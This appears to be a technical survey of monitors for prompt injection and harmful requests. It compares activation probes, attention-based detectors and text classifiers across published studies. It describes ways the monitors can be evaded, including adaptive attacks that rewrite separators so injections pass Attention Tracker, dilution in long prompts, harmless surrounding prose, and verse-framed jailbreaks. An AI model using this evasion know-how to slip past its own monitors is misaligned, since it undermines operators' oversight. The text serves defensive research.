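To train a probe, researchers collect texts with known labels, for example clean documents and documents with a planted instruction. They run each text through the language model and save the activations at one layer, either for the last token or averaged over all tokens. Each text then becomes a vector **z** of several thousand numbers with a label. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

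p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w·z)))

Here p is the estimated probability of an attack, w is a list of coefficients, one for each number in z, and b is a constant. Training changes only w and b, so the language model stays the same.

Suppose z is (2, −1, 0.5), the coefficients w are (1.5, 0.5, −1), and b is −1. The dot product is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. Adding b gives 1, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.73. If the text contains an attack, the training penalty is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the text is clean, the penalty is −log 0.27 = 1.31. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average penalty over all the examples. Researchers usually repeat this for several layers and keep the one whose probe does best on held-out examples.

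*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe for prompt injection in this way on Llama-3.1-8B. It used 20,000 texts of up to about 10,000 words, half of them with an inserted instruction. The model processes each text without the user's instruction, and the probe reads the activations at the last token. PIShield therefore tests whether a text contains an instruction, while Attention Tracker tests whether the text draws attention away from a particular task. No layer gave good results on a version of Llama without instruction training, so the signal probably depends on the model having learned to follow instructions.

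### PIShield against eight other detectors

The PIShield paper is unusual in testing attention weights, activations and text on the same inputs. Zou and colleagues measured false positives on four datasets of short texts and two of long documents, and they measured missed attacks on eight other datasets. The table omits InjecGuard, one of the text classifiers.

| Detector | What it reads | False-positive rate, short texts | False-positive rate, long documents | Average false-negative rate |
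|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Activations | 0–1% | 0–2% | 1% |
| TaskTracker | Activations | 0–5% | 71–86% | 32% |
| Attention Tracker | Attention weights | 0% | 98–99% | 55% |
| DataSentinel | Text | 0–1% | 100% | 10% |
| Prompt-Guard | Text | 10–93% | 33–35% | 9% |
| PromptArmor | Text | 0–4% | 1–3% | 46% |
| PIGuard | Text | 0–3% | 0% | 70% |
| Protect AI's detector | Text | 1–23% | 13–22% | 76% |

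Attention Tracker flagged almost every long document, clean or attacked. On the four short benchmarks, it raised no false alarms but missed between 53% and 100% of the attacks. A fixed threshold would produce this pattern if long documents dilute the instruction's share of attention. Even on the short texts, Zou and colleagues found no single threshold that kept both false alarms and missed attacks low on all four datasets. They report error rates but not AUROC, so it is unclear whether a separate threshold for each dataset would have worked.

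Zou and colleagues measured a 53% miss rate on Open-Prompt-Injection, whereas Jia and colleagues had measured 0% there. One likely reason is that Jia and colleagues used only the combined attack, while Zou and colleagues averaged over eight attack types.

Long documents were a problem for other kinds of monitor too. TaskTracker, which compares the model's activations before and after it reads the data, and DataSentinel, a language model trained specifically for detection, both raised false alarms on most of these documents. PIShield's training texts included long documents, which probably helped.

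PIShield's lead may be overstated. Its developers ran the comparison, and three of them also worked on Jia and colleagues' evaluation, so the two poor results for Attention Tracker aren't fully independent. For text classifiers that can't process a long document at once, Zou and colleagues split the document and counted it as an attack if the classifier flagged any part, which gives the classifier many chances to raise a false alarm. Both papers also tried adaptive attacks, most of which got past Attention Tracker but not past PIShield.

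A more serious concern is that a probe like this may respond to other differences between the two halves of its training data rather than to attacks. Kale and Vishwanath found in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) that text length and position in the conversation alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard evaluation, without using the model. Ordinary probes flagged 92 to 98% of harmless texts formatted like an injection. Adding such texts to the training data lowered the rate to 3 to 16% across six models in familiar applications. The extra data also improved a filter that reads only text. So if a probe beats a text classifier, the cause may be better training examples rather than access to the model's internals.

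### Attacks that the model obeys

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared Attention Tracker, PIShield and three other internal methods on two 2026 models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. For each model, they used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts, and calculated AUROC separately for attacks the model obeyed and attacks it ignored. The exposure probe in the table is a linear probe that other researchers designed to detect when an agent has just read an injection.

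| Method | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, ignored | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

Of the five methods, Attention Tracker was best at detecting attacks that worked, and PIShield was best at detecting those that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognise and reject a blatant attack, while a subtler one may leave a weaker trace of recognition but still influence the reply. The model has to draw on planted text to obey it, and attention at the end of the prompt partly reflects that.

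In the BASIS tests, by contrast, Attention Tracker flagged all the attacks that the model ignored, but those attacks were quite different. They were blunt demands at the end of short texts, whereas Gupta and Tembey's were often part of a plausible document. In one, the model has to summarise a support chat in which a customer demands that the agent disable logging and reveal its system prompt, and the agent refuses. A model can summarise such an exchange without treating the demand as its own task, so its attention may hardly shift.

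Some of Attention Tracker's lead could come from how Gupta and Tembey built the test. They strengthened some failed attacks by adding a line that presents the planted instruction as the controlling request, and kept the versions that then worked. These versions make up 41% of the obeyed attacks on Gemma, so a detector could score well there by reacting to the added line. On Qwen they make up only 7%, and the gap between obeyed and ignored attacks is just as wide, so the added line can't be the main explanation.

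The test also put PIShield at a disadvantage. Gupta and Tembey gave the probe the complete prompt, while the original version reads only the data. Because the complete prompt includes the user's task, every benign prompt contained an instruction. Even so, PIShield's AUROC over all attacks on Gemma was 0.935, compared with 0.707 for Attention Tracker. On Qwen, both scored 0.79.

With no text classifier in the comparison, it can't show whether 0.949 is better than an operator could get from reading the prompt.

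### Probes and guard models on harmful requests

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compared probes directly with text classifiers on plainly harmful requests. The probes were trained on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to mislead safety systems. They read the activations from layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B, averaged over the prompt. The comparison included two guard models (text classifiers for unsafe content) and three general language models prompted to act as strict safety classifiers. It did not include attention-based detectors.

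| Monitor | F1 on about 1,700 test prompts | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 86.9 | 5,377 |
| Polynomial probe | 88.5 | 1.4 million |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 86.6 | Not public |
| Claude 3 Haiku, prompted | 83.2 | Not public |
| o3-mini, prompted | 82.0 | Not public |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76.9 | 8.0 billion |
| ShieldGemma, at its best threshold | 69.9 | 2.6 billion |

The polynomial probe, the paper's own method, adds products of activations to the linear sum, so it can respond to combinations of activations. It scored 1.6 points higher than the linear probe, with about 250 times as many parameters.

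A linear probe with 5,377 parameters did slightly better than GPT-4o mini. But the probes had trained on tens of thousands of prompts from the same collection, while the other monitors had no special training for it. Oldfield and colleagues point this out and add that they did little to optimise the prompt for the language models. Those models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

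The probes had partly learned one dataset's definition of harm. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, only 33% of the prompts the linear probe flagged were labeled toxic. The more complex probes also flagged prompts labeled harmless, including a request for a love story in which the girl dies.

In Liu, He and colleagues' *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, a detector that combines probes from several layers also outperformed Llama Guard 3 on seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In McKenzie and colleagues' test on high-stakes conversations, however, the best language model beat the best probe at a false-positive rate of 1%. Probes are competitive with text classifiers, but which performs better depends on the task and on how relevant each one's training data is.

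### Reading the original computation or rereading the text

A probe might beat a text classifier only because it uses a more capable model. If so, an operator could save the conversation, have the same model reread it later and get much the same result. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much would be lost by rereading the conversation later.

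In the main task, a user describes a personal dispute, asks whether they were in the wrong and hints at an answer. The model gives the answer the hint suggests, and the monitor has to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers know the correct label because they also ran the model with the hint removed.

The monitor is a small trained add-on that switches on after the model has answered and uses the internal states from that run. For comparison, the researchers trained similar monitors on states from three altered runs: a paraphrase of the conversation, the same words in a single message, and the original conversation with an extra system prompt. All the monitors had to predict what happened in the original run, and their scores are AUROCs.

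| States available to the monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same words in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Extra system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Access to the original run improved the AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. The gain was consistent and also appeared in a second task, where a proposed code change contained a planted instruction for an agent to accept the change. In the dispute task, the gain was often larger in borderline cases, where a paraphrase changed whether the hint affected the answer.

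Even the altered runs gave the monitor access to the same model's internal states, so the experiment doesn't measure the gap between a probe and an ordinary text classifier. Oldfield and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which methods that use activations had no consistent advantage over text alone. They didn't test attention weights separately, but their result suggests that an operator who can't instrument the live system could run an attention-based detector on a second copy of the model and lose little accuracy, except perhaps on borderline prompts.

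### The comparisons together

Jia and colleagues, who developed AlignSentinel, also ran a focus-score detector, a method based on activation differences, and Prompt-Guard on one benchmark. This test and the PIShield tests are two comparisons of attention weights, activations, and text on the same inputs. Prompt-Guard classified the incoming text in both.

None of the studies here reports results for a separate output classifier, so none compares one with attention-based detectors, probes and input classifiers. This omission matters most for alarms meant to catch only successful attacks, because an output classifier can look for signs that an attack has worked, while an attention-based detector has to predict success from the prompt. Nobody has measured how much that prediction adds to what an output classifier can detect.

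| Study | Model | Monitors compared | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma-2-9B | Attention Tracker, ShieldGemma, self-reflection | Attacks caught; worst false-positive rate on any benign email | Attention Tracker caught 87% and 69% at 10%; ShieldGemma did best, with no false positives |
| Jia and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2-1.5B for Attention Tracker | Attention Tracker, Prompt-Guard | AUROC and error rates | Attention Tracker: AUROC 1.00, but 69% missed on MMLU-PI; Prompt-Guard: 84–89% false positives |
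| Qin and colleagues, 2026 | Six models, 0.6–32 billion parameters | Attention Tracker, BASIS, text classifiers, prompted language model | AUROC | Both attention-based detectors 1.000; text-based detectors 0.921–0.985 |
| Zou and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B for PIShield | Two activation-based detectors, Attention Tracker, six text-based detectors | Average false-positive and false-negative rates | PIShield 0.5% and 1.4%; Attention Tracker 33% and 55% |
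| Gupta and Tembey, 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B, Gemma-4-26B | Attention Tracker and four methods based on activations | AUROC on obeyed attacks | Attention Tracker 0.949 and 0.887; PIShield 0.637 and 0.821 |
| Oldfield and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma-3-27B for the probes | Probes, guard models, prompted language models | F1 on harmful requests | Linear probe 86.9; best prompted model 86.6; best guard model 76.9 |
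| Oldfield and colleagues, 2026 | Four Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models | Monitors with original or altered internal states | AUROC | Original states better by at most 0.014 |

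## Tests on inputs unlike those the detector was built on

Hung and colleagues chose Attention Tracker's heads using 30 short sentences and argued that the same heads would work on other datasets. In a Qwen model, the heads with the largest gap between attacks and normal prompts were much the same across three collections of short texts. But an agent that manages someone's bank account reads long lists of transactions, unlike those sentences. Kawasaki and Lee tested whether attention can still be used to detect an attack in such lists.

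### Attention Tracker on agent tasks

Kawasaki and Lee used the same five open models as Hung and colleagues, and four datasets:

- deepset, the collection of short prompts from the earlier tests
- LLMail-Inject, 272 attack emails from a competition to hijack an email assistant, plus 272 benign emails that they made by having GPT-4o-mini delete the attacks
- InjecAgent, 992 attacks and 16 benign inputs for agents that call tools
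- AgentDojo, where the attacks sit inside records that an agent retrieves during a multi-step task (they used 51 inputs from its banking and workplace-chat tasks)

In the agent tasks, the user's request counted as the instruction and the tool's output as the data. Kawasaki and Lee also built a detector, AttnDA, which uses the same attention ratios as Attention Tracker but combines them differently. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the five models. "Synthetic" means the detector was trained only on sentences like those Hung and colleagues used, and "same dataset" means it was trained on other examples from the dataset it was tested on.

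| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

With its usual calibration, Attention Tracker did little better than guessing on AgentDojo, although its score ranged from 0.39 on Qwen2 to 0.83 on Gemma 2. Reselecting the heads using AgentDojo examples barely helped. AttnDA reached 0.94 with the same examples and the same ratios, so the attention weights contained evidence of the attacks, but Attention Tracker lost it when combining the heads.

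At an AUROC of 0.57, no threshold gives acceptable error rates. This is a worse failure than the one Jia and colleagues found on exam questions, where Attention Tracker missed 69% of attacks but still ranked them above the clean inputs, so a new threshold would have fixed the problem.

### A coefficient for every head

Attention Tracker gives each selected head an equal say and ignores the rest. AttnDA uses Fisher's linear discriminant, a method from 1936 for separating two groups with a weighted sum. The coefficient for head *h* is

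wₕ = (μ_attack − μ_benign) / ((1 − ε)(σ²_attack + σ²_benign) + ε)

The μ terms are the head's average instruction ratio on attacks and on benign inputs, and the σ² terms are the variances. The constant ε keeps the coefficient from becoming huge when a head hardly varies. The detector multiplies each head's ratio by its coefficient, adds up the results, and treats a higher total as more suspicious.

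In the earlier example, two heads' average attention to the instruction fell from 0.70 to 0.30 under attack. The steadier head had standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05, so its variances sum to 0.0034 and, with ε at zero, its coefficient is −0.40 / 0.0034, or about −118. The noisier head had standard deviations of 0.08, so its coefficient is −0.40 / 0.0128, or about −31. Attention Tracker drops the noisier head, while AttnDA keeps it with a coefficient about a quarter the size of the steadier head's.

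Suppose a third head's ratio rises from 0.30 to 0.50 under attack, again with standard deviations of 0.08. Its coefficient is about +16. Attention Tracker cannot select this head because it accepts only heads whose attention to the instruction falls under attack.

Many heads behaved like the third one. On AgentDojo, 41.7% of the heads in Qwen2-1.5B, about 140 of 336, gave the instruction a larger share of attention when an attack was present. These heads accounted for 27.1% of the total squared coefficients, compared with at most 3.6% on any other dataset. On this model, Attention Tracker scored 0.44 even with AgentDojo training, and AttnDA scored 0.88.

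Kawasaki and Lee also used cosine similarity, where 0 means no relation, to compare the coefficients that AttnDA learned from different datasets. Deepset and LLMail-Inject had a similarity of 0.65. AgentDojo's similarity to the other datasets was only 0.06 to 0.17, although coefficients learned from different resamples of AgentDojo had an average similarity of 0.80. AgentDojo therefore seems to involve different heads, rather than the same heads with more noise. There is too little data to tell which heads, since about a quarter of the coefficients often changed sign between resamples.

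A falling instruction share indicates an attack in short texts, but on AgentDojo the share rises during attacks in many attention heads, so a fall is not a general sign of prompt injection.

#### Fitting the familiar data too closely

AttnDA treats each head separately. A fuller version of the discriminant also models how heads vary together, so that evidence shared by two heads doesn't count twice. But with 336 heads, the covariance matrix has 112,896 entries, and AgentDojo supplied only 51 examples for training and testing combined. The next table shows the results for four versions that Kawasaki and Lee trained on AgentDojo with the Qwen model.

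| What the version models | AgentDojo | deepset | LLMail-Inject | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships between all heads | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Relationships within each layer | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Each head's variance only (AttnDA) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Only the difference in averages | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.74 |

An operator who chose the version with the best score on AgentDojo would have had the worst scores on the other datasets. An AUROC of 0.26 is much worse than guessing, since it means the detector scored the benign input as more suspicious in about three-quarters of the pairs. AttnDA scored somewhat lower on AgentDojo but stayed above 0.8 on every dataset. The version with all relationships was an exception to this pattern, because it did best on deepset. The test also covers only one model and one training set.

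### Transfer from one dataset to another

Operators often have no examples of future attacks. Kawasaki and Lee therefore trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on the other three, which gives 12 combinations. They included a probe, which was a logistic regression on the last layer's activations at the last token.

| Detector | Average AUROC, same dataset | Average AUROC, other datasets | Best AUROC on AgentDojo after training elsewhere |
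|---|---|---|---|
| AttnDA | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Last-layer probe | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The probe had the best average on familiar data but fell almost to chance on the rest. Kawasaki and Lee suggest this is because the probe has more coefficients to estimate and because activations contain details, such as particular keywords, that a classifier can memorise. Attention weights contain less of this detail, which may help when the topic changes.

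However, the 0.58 comes from a simple probe with narrow training, so it doesn't represent probes in general. Kawasaki and Lee used only the last layer, while researchers usually try several, and they trained the probe on one small dataset at a time. PIShield, the probe that did well on long documents in Zou and colleagues' comparison, was trained on 20,000 texts.

AttnDA's lead over Attention Tracker is also uncertain outside AgentDojo. When AttnDA was trained and tested on AgentDojo, its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.84 to 1.00, well above Attention Tracker's 0.62. When it was trained on AgentDojo and tested on the other three datasets, each interval included Attention Tracker's average. The intervals would be wider if they included the uncertainty from training on so few examples.

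InjecAgent has only 16 benign inputs, too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. The benign emails in LLMail-Inject are attack emails with text removed, so they are usually shorter, and the instruction tends to get a larger share of the attention in a shorter text. Length could therefore explain part of the good scores on that dataset. All five models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, and GPU memory limited how much of AgentDojo the researchers could use.

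### How length can dilute the signal

Agent inputs are much longer than deepset prompts, which could dilute the attention an injected instruction receives. As an invented example, suppose a head scores each of 20 instruction tokens 3 points higher than ordinary data tokens. The softmax then gives each instruction token e³, or about 20, times the weight of a data token. With 100 data tokens, the instruction's share of the attention is 402 / (402 + 100) = 0.80. With 2,000, it is 402 / (402 + 2,000) = 0.17.

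In the attacked versions below, 15 of the data tokens belong to a planted instruction, and the head scores them as highly as the tokens in the user's instruction. The last column shows the same calculation for a head that scores instruction tokens 8 points higher instead of 3.

| Data tokens | Planted tokens among them | Instruction's share, 3 points higher | Instruction's share, 8 points higher |
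|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 15 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| 2,000 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.56 |

With the first head, a threshold of 0.65 separates the two short prompts but flags both long ones. The long benign document scores as more suspicious than the short attack. A separate threshold for long inputs would have to fall between 0.15 and 0.17, and ordinary variation between documents could easily exceed that gap. With the second head, 0.65 works at both lengths.

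A gap as large as the second head's may explain why Hung and colleagues found that length had little effect on the focus score. Their result covers only Llama3 and may not hold for data that draws attention without being an attack, such as tool output full of field names, account numbers and requests.

Kawasaki and Lee plotted the focus score against input length on Llama3 and found that attacked and benign AgentDojo inputs overlapped heavily, while deepset prompts formed clearer groups. But AgentDojo inputs differ from deepset prompts in both structure and length, so the plot can't separate their effects. Attention Tracker's false alarms on nearly all of Zou and colleagues' long documents fit the dilution explanation better. A direct test would pad the same agent record to several lengths, with and without the attack, and track each head's attention.

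#### Style as a confounder

Attention patterns also change with the style of a prompt. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, gave Qwen3-14B 1,197 harmful requests in prose and 1,200 verse versions. The model replied unsafely to 47% of the verse prompts and 10% of the prose ones. They condensed each reply's attention to the prompt into 72 numbers and trained classifiers on them. A linear classifier distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but within either format it predicted whether the reply would be unsafe with only about 66% accuracy.

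If most attacks in a training set were in verse and most benign prompts in prose, a classifier trained on these numbers could score well by recognising verse, but it would then fail on attacks in prose. Some of the 98.5% may reflect length, because the verse prompts were 3.3 times as long on average and the method averages attention per token. Sorokoletova and colleagues also kept only the strongest weight across the heads at each position, which could hide individual heads that do respond to unsafe replies.

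### Probes that recognise the dataset

Probes can fail in the same way. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-layer activations of seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one collection of harmless prompts and one of harmful requests. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on new prompts from the same collections, but the probes detected between 0% and 43% of the requests in two other collections of harmful requests.

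Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o then rephrased a sample of them, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing typical of the collections of harmful requests. They also reacted to single words, flagging 40 to 80% of harmless prompts such as one about killing a Python process.

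When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of the models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly in each of four collections, including the two on which the probes had failed. The information was therefore available in the models, but training on two narrow collections gave the probe an easier way to separate the two collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases also scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data.

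Training on more varied data helps, but performance still drops on datasets left out of training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary text. In the usual test, where every dataset is represented in training, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. On three other models it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

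An average of 0.912 is far better than Wang and colleagues' results would suggest, but the individual results differ greatly. With a fixed threshold, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks without training on them, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The Llama probe also caught only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and raised false alarms on 17% of a collection of office emails. The best threshold varied widely across the held-out datasets.

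Fomin found that a simple classifier could use the same activations to identify a prompt's dataset with 89% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only benign prompts, so identifying the dataset was enough to classify its prompts correctly. Removing the activation directions that best identified the dataset made the probe slightly worse overall, probably because some of those directions also carry information about attacks. Six other standard remedies didn't close the gap either.

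McKenzie and colleagues had better results with training data built to avoid such shortcuts. They used GPT-4o to generate varied high- and low-stakes situations, then to write requests for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could classify too easily. Probes trained only on this synthetic data had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six unfamiliar datasets, including medical records, mental health conversations and tool use.

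That test was easier than a live service in one respect, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data and the researchers dropped cases where its rating was ambiguous. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted language model. The probes still relied on some shortcuts. For example, a question about leaving through emergency exit doors with a food delivery was classified as high-stakes, but the classification changed when the researchers deleted "emergency".

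#### A short attack in a very long prompt

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a failure at Google DeepMind that resembles dilution in attention-based detectors. Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or inside large amounts of ordinary code. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

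A linear probe with mean pooling gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score +4 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is +1.5, but in one of 10,000 tokens it is about −0.98, so a threshold of zero misses the attack. Taking the highest score instead gives +4 in both cases. But this makes false alarms more likely on long benign prompts, because any one of a million tokens can score high by accident.

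Kramár and colleagues tested several compromises. One, the rolling-window probe, averages the token scores in every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Another, MultiMax, takes the highest token score from each of several scoring functions and adds them up.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with mean pooling | 99.1% | 0.5% |
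| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The attention probe's learned weights did not prevent dilution in prompts much longer than its training data. Training on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times the resources. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts. Taking maxima carried a risk of false alarms. A version of MultiMax with 20 scoring functions missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the benign long prompts.

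Besides length, it mattered whether a conversation became malicious over several turns. In those conversations, the rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks and prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. The team chose its thresholds to avoid false alarms on ordinary traffic, counting each one ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so some of these misses reflect that choice.

### Text classifiers at a fixed threshold

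Text classifiers don't depend on a model's internal state, but they also learn from particular collections of attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released classifiers and Qwen2.5-7B, a language model prompted to act as a judge. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign deepset prompts and kept that threshold for other data. In the planted attacks, the instruction came at the end of an email or a table. Each cell gives the share of attacks missed, followed by the AUROC.

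| Attacks | Protect AI's detector | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Qwen2.5-7B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed directly (deepset) | 55%; 0.882 | 53%; 0.942 | 84%; 0.777 | 31%; 0.960 |
| Planted scams and misinformation | 65%; 0.444 | 22%; 0.894 | 90%; 0.694 | 47%; 0.929 |
| Planted commands with harmless wording | 69%; 0.424 | 69%; 0.625 | 97%; 0.585 | 81%; 0.909 |
| Jailbreaks | 14%; 0.986 | 1%; 0.993 | 8%; 0.955 | 8%; 0.961 |

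Planted commands with harmless wording, such as an order to translate or encode the answer, were the hardest for all four. Unlike the others, the judge failed because its threshold was too high. It still ranked most attacks above the clean documents and flagged only 0.1% of the clean ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many more attacks. Protect AI's detector ranked these inputs worse than chance and flagged 40% of the clean documents, so no new threshold could make it useful there.

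Biswas tested whether the extra length of a document explained the low scores. Protect AI's detector gave a command an average score of 0.007 when about 600 characters of coherent, harmless text surrounded it, but 0.600 when the same length of meaningless padding did, which suggests that ordinary prose hid the command rather than length alone. The Prompt Guard models responded more to harmful wording, and the larger one scored harmlessly worded commands near zero even without a document around them.

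When Biswas ran the planted attacks on two small Qwen models, the missed attacks worked about as often as the detected ones. The two larger classifiers missed 53 to 68% of the planted attacks that worked.

The paper's headline claim, that the classifiers are almost certain whenever they miss an attack, is weaker than it sounds because the near-certainty follows mostly from where the thresholds were. The three classifiers had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, and a missed attack by definition scores below the threshold. Even at the highest threshold, a miss means that the classifier gave the text at least a 97.2% chance of being safe.

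False alarm rates also varied. Protect AI's detector flagged 46% of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections, the larger Prompt Guard model 19%, the smaller one 13% and the judge 2.9%.

Fomin compared text classifiers with the Llama probe, which had not been trained on the dataset under test. On planted injections, the probe caught 53% at a false-positive rate of 3.7%, while Llama Guard caught 27% at 3.0% and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% at 0.4%. Llama Guard did better than the probe on plainly harmful requests, catching 97% compared with 65%. Llama Guard is trained to detect such requests, so its lead there is expected.

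The performance of a prompted judge depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. With four versions of the instructions, Llama-3.1-8B caught between 11% and 93% of the same injections, and its false-positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. The version with the highest detection rate flagged 91% of one set of benign emails.

### Why these failures don't yet rank the detectors

A longer input can push attention-based detectors and mean-pooled probes towards opposite errors. As a benign document grows, the instruction's share of attention can fall until Attention Tracker raises a false alarm. As harmless text accumulates around an attack, it dominates the average activation and the probe misses the attack. For the text classifiers in Biswas's test, coherent prose around a command could lower its score even at a fixed length.

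The remedies also differ between detectors. Attention Tracker gained a lot from training examples on InjecAgent, but on AgentDojo it also needed to combine heads differently. Probes gained from more varied training data and, for long prompts, from different pooling. The Qwen judge mostly needed a new threshold. An operator who measured only the error rate after a change of inputs would see it rise in all three cases and might apply the wrong fix. Checking AUROC on a few hundred labelled examples from the new setting would at least show whether moving the threshold can help.

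The existing tests can't be used to rank the monitors because they differ in almost everything that affects the result. Kawasaki and Lee compared attention-based detectors with a probe but not with a text classifier. Fomin compared probes with text classifiers but left out attention-based detectors. Wang, McKenzie and Kramár and their colleagues studied harmful or high-stakes requests, which may contain no planted instruction for attention to shift towards. None of these studies measured how changing only the language affects the three kinds of monitor, and none tested a separate output classifier.

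Training data may matter more than the type of signal. Kawasaki and Lee trained their probe on one dataset at a time, and it averaged 0.58 on the others. Fomin trained a probe on all but one of a large collection of datasets, and it reached 0.912 on the one left out. The test sets and models also differ, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of varied training data. Nobody has trained AttnDA on a collection like Fomin's. Training it, a well-chosen probe and a text classifier on one such collection would show whether attention weights transfer better in general or only when the training data is narrow.

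## Tests against attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows how a detector works can search for planted text that it misses. The model must also obey that text for the attack to work.

The success of an attacker's search depends partly on the attacker's access. An attacker with full access has a copy of the model and the detector, and can calculate which changes to the text would make an alarm less likely. An attacker who can see only the detector's scores can submit a text, see how suspicious it looked and try again. An attacker with neither kind of access sees only what the assistant does in response. Full access is realistic when a company runs an openly available model with a published detector.

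### Attention Tracker

Jia and colleagues gave the attacker full access to Attention Tracker and to Qwen2-1.5B, the small model whose attention it used. They ran the search on 50 inputs from Open-Prompt-Injection and 25 from MMLU-PI, their benchmark of exam questions. The attacker could change only the separator (the text between the original data and the planted instruction), both the separator and the instruction, or everything it had planted. The first row of the table repeats the earlier results for stock attacks on the full benchmarks.

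| What the attacker could change | Attacks missed, Open-Prompt-Injection | Attacks missed, MMLU-PI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (stock attack) | 0% | 69% |
| Separator | 66% | 100% |
| Separator and instruction | 96% | 100% |
| All the planted text | 96% | 100% |

Every input that passed the detector still made the model give the attacker's answer.

The Open-Prompt-Injection column is more informative because Attention Tracker's threshold was already badly placed on MMLU-PI. On Open-Prompt-Injection, it caught every stock attack but missed 33 of the 50 adaptive attacks when the attacker could change only the separator. Jia and colleagues give only miss rates for the adaptive attacks, so a stricter threshold might have caught some of them. They suggest that rewriting the instruction helped the attacker because the text no longer seemed to contain a clear instruction, even though the model still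 followed it.

The paper says a low focus score indicates a clean input, while Attention Tracker treats a low score as indicating an attack. The most likely explanation is that the paper's description reverses the sign, since a search that actually lowered the focus score would have set off more alarms, not fewer.

### Normal attention in a hijacked model

In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could accompany the same output. The attack on Attention Tracker showed something similar for monitoring. The model gave the attacker's answer even when the selected heads attended to the user's instruction about as much as they do on a clean input. An attack can therefore succeed without reducing those heads' focus on the instruction. Low focus also doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed, because in the BASIS tests Attention Tracker flagged hundreds of attacks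 that the model ignored.

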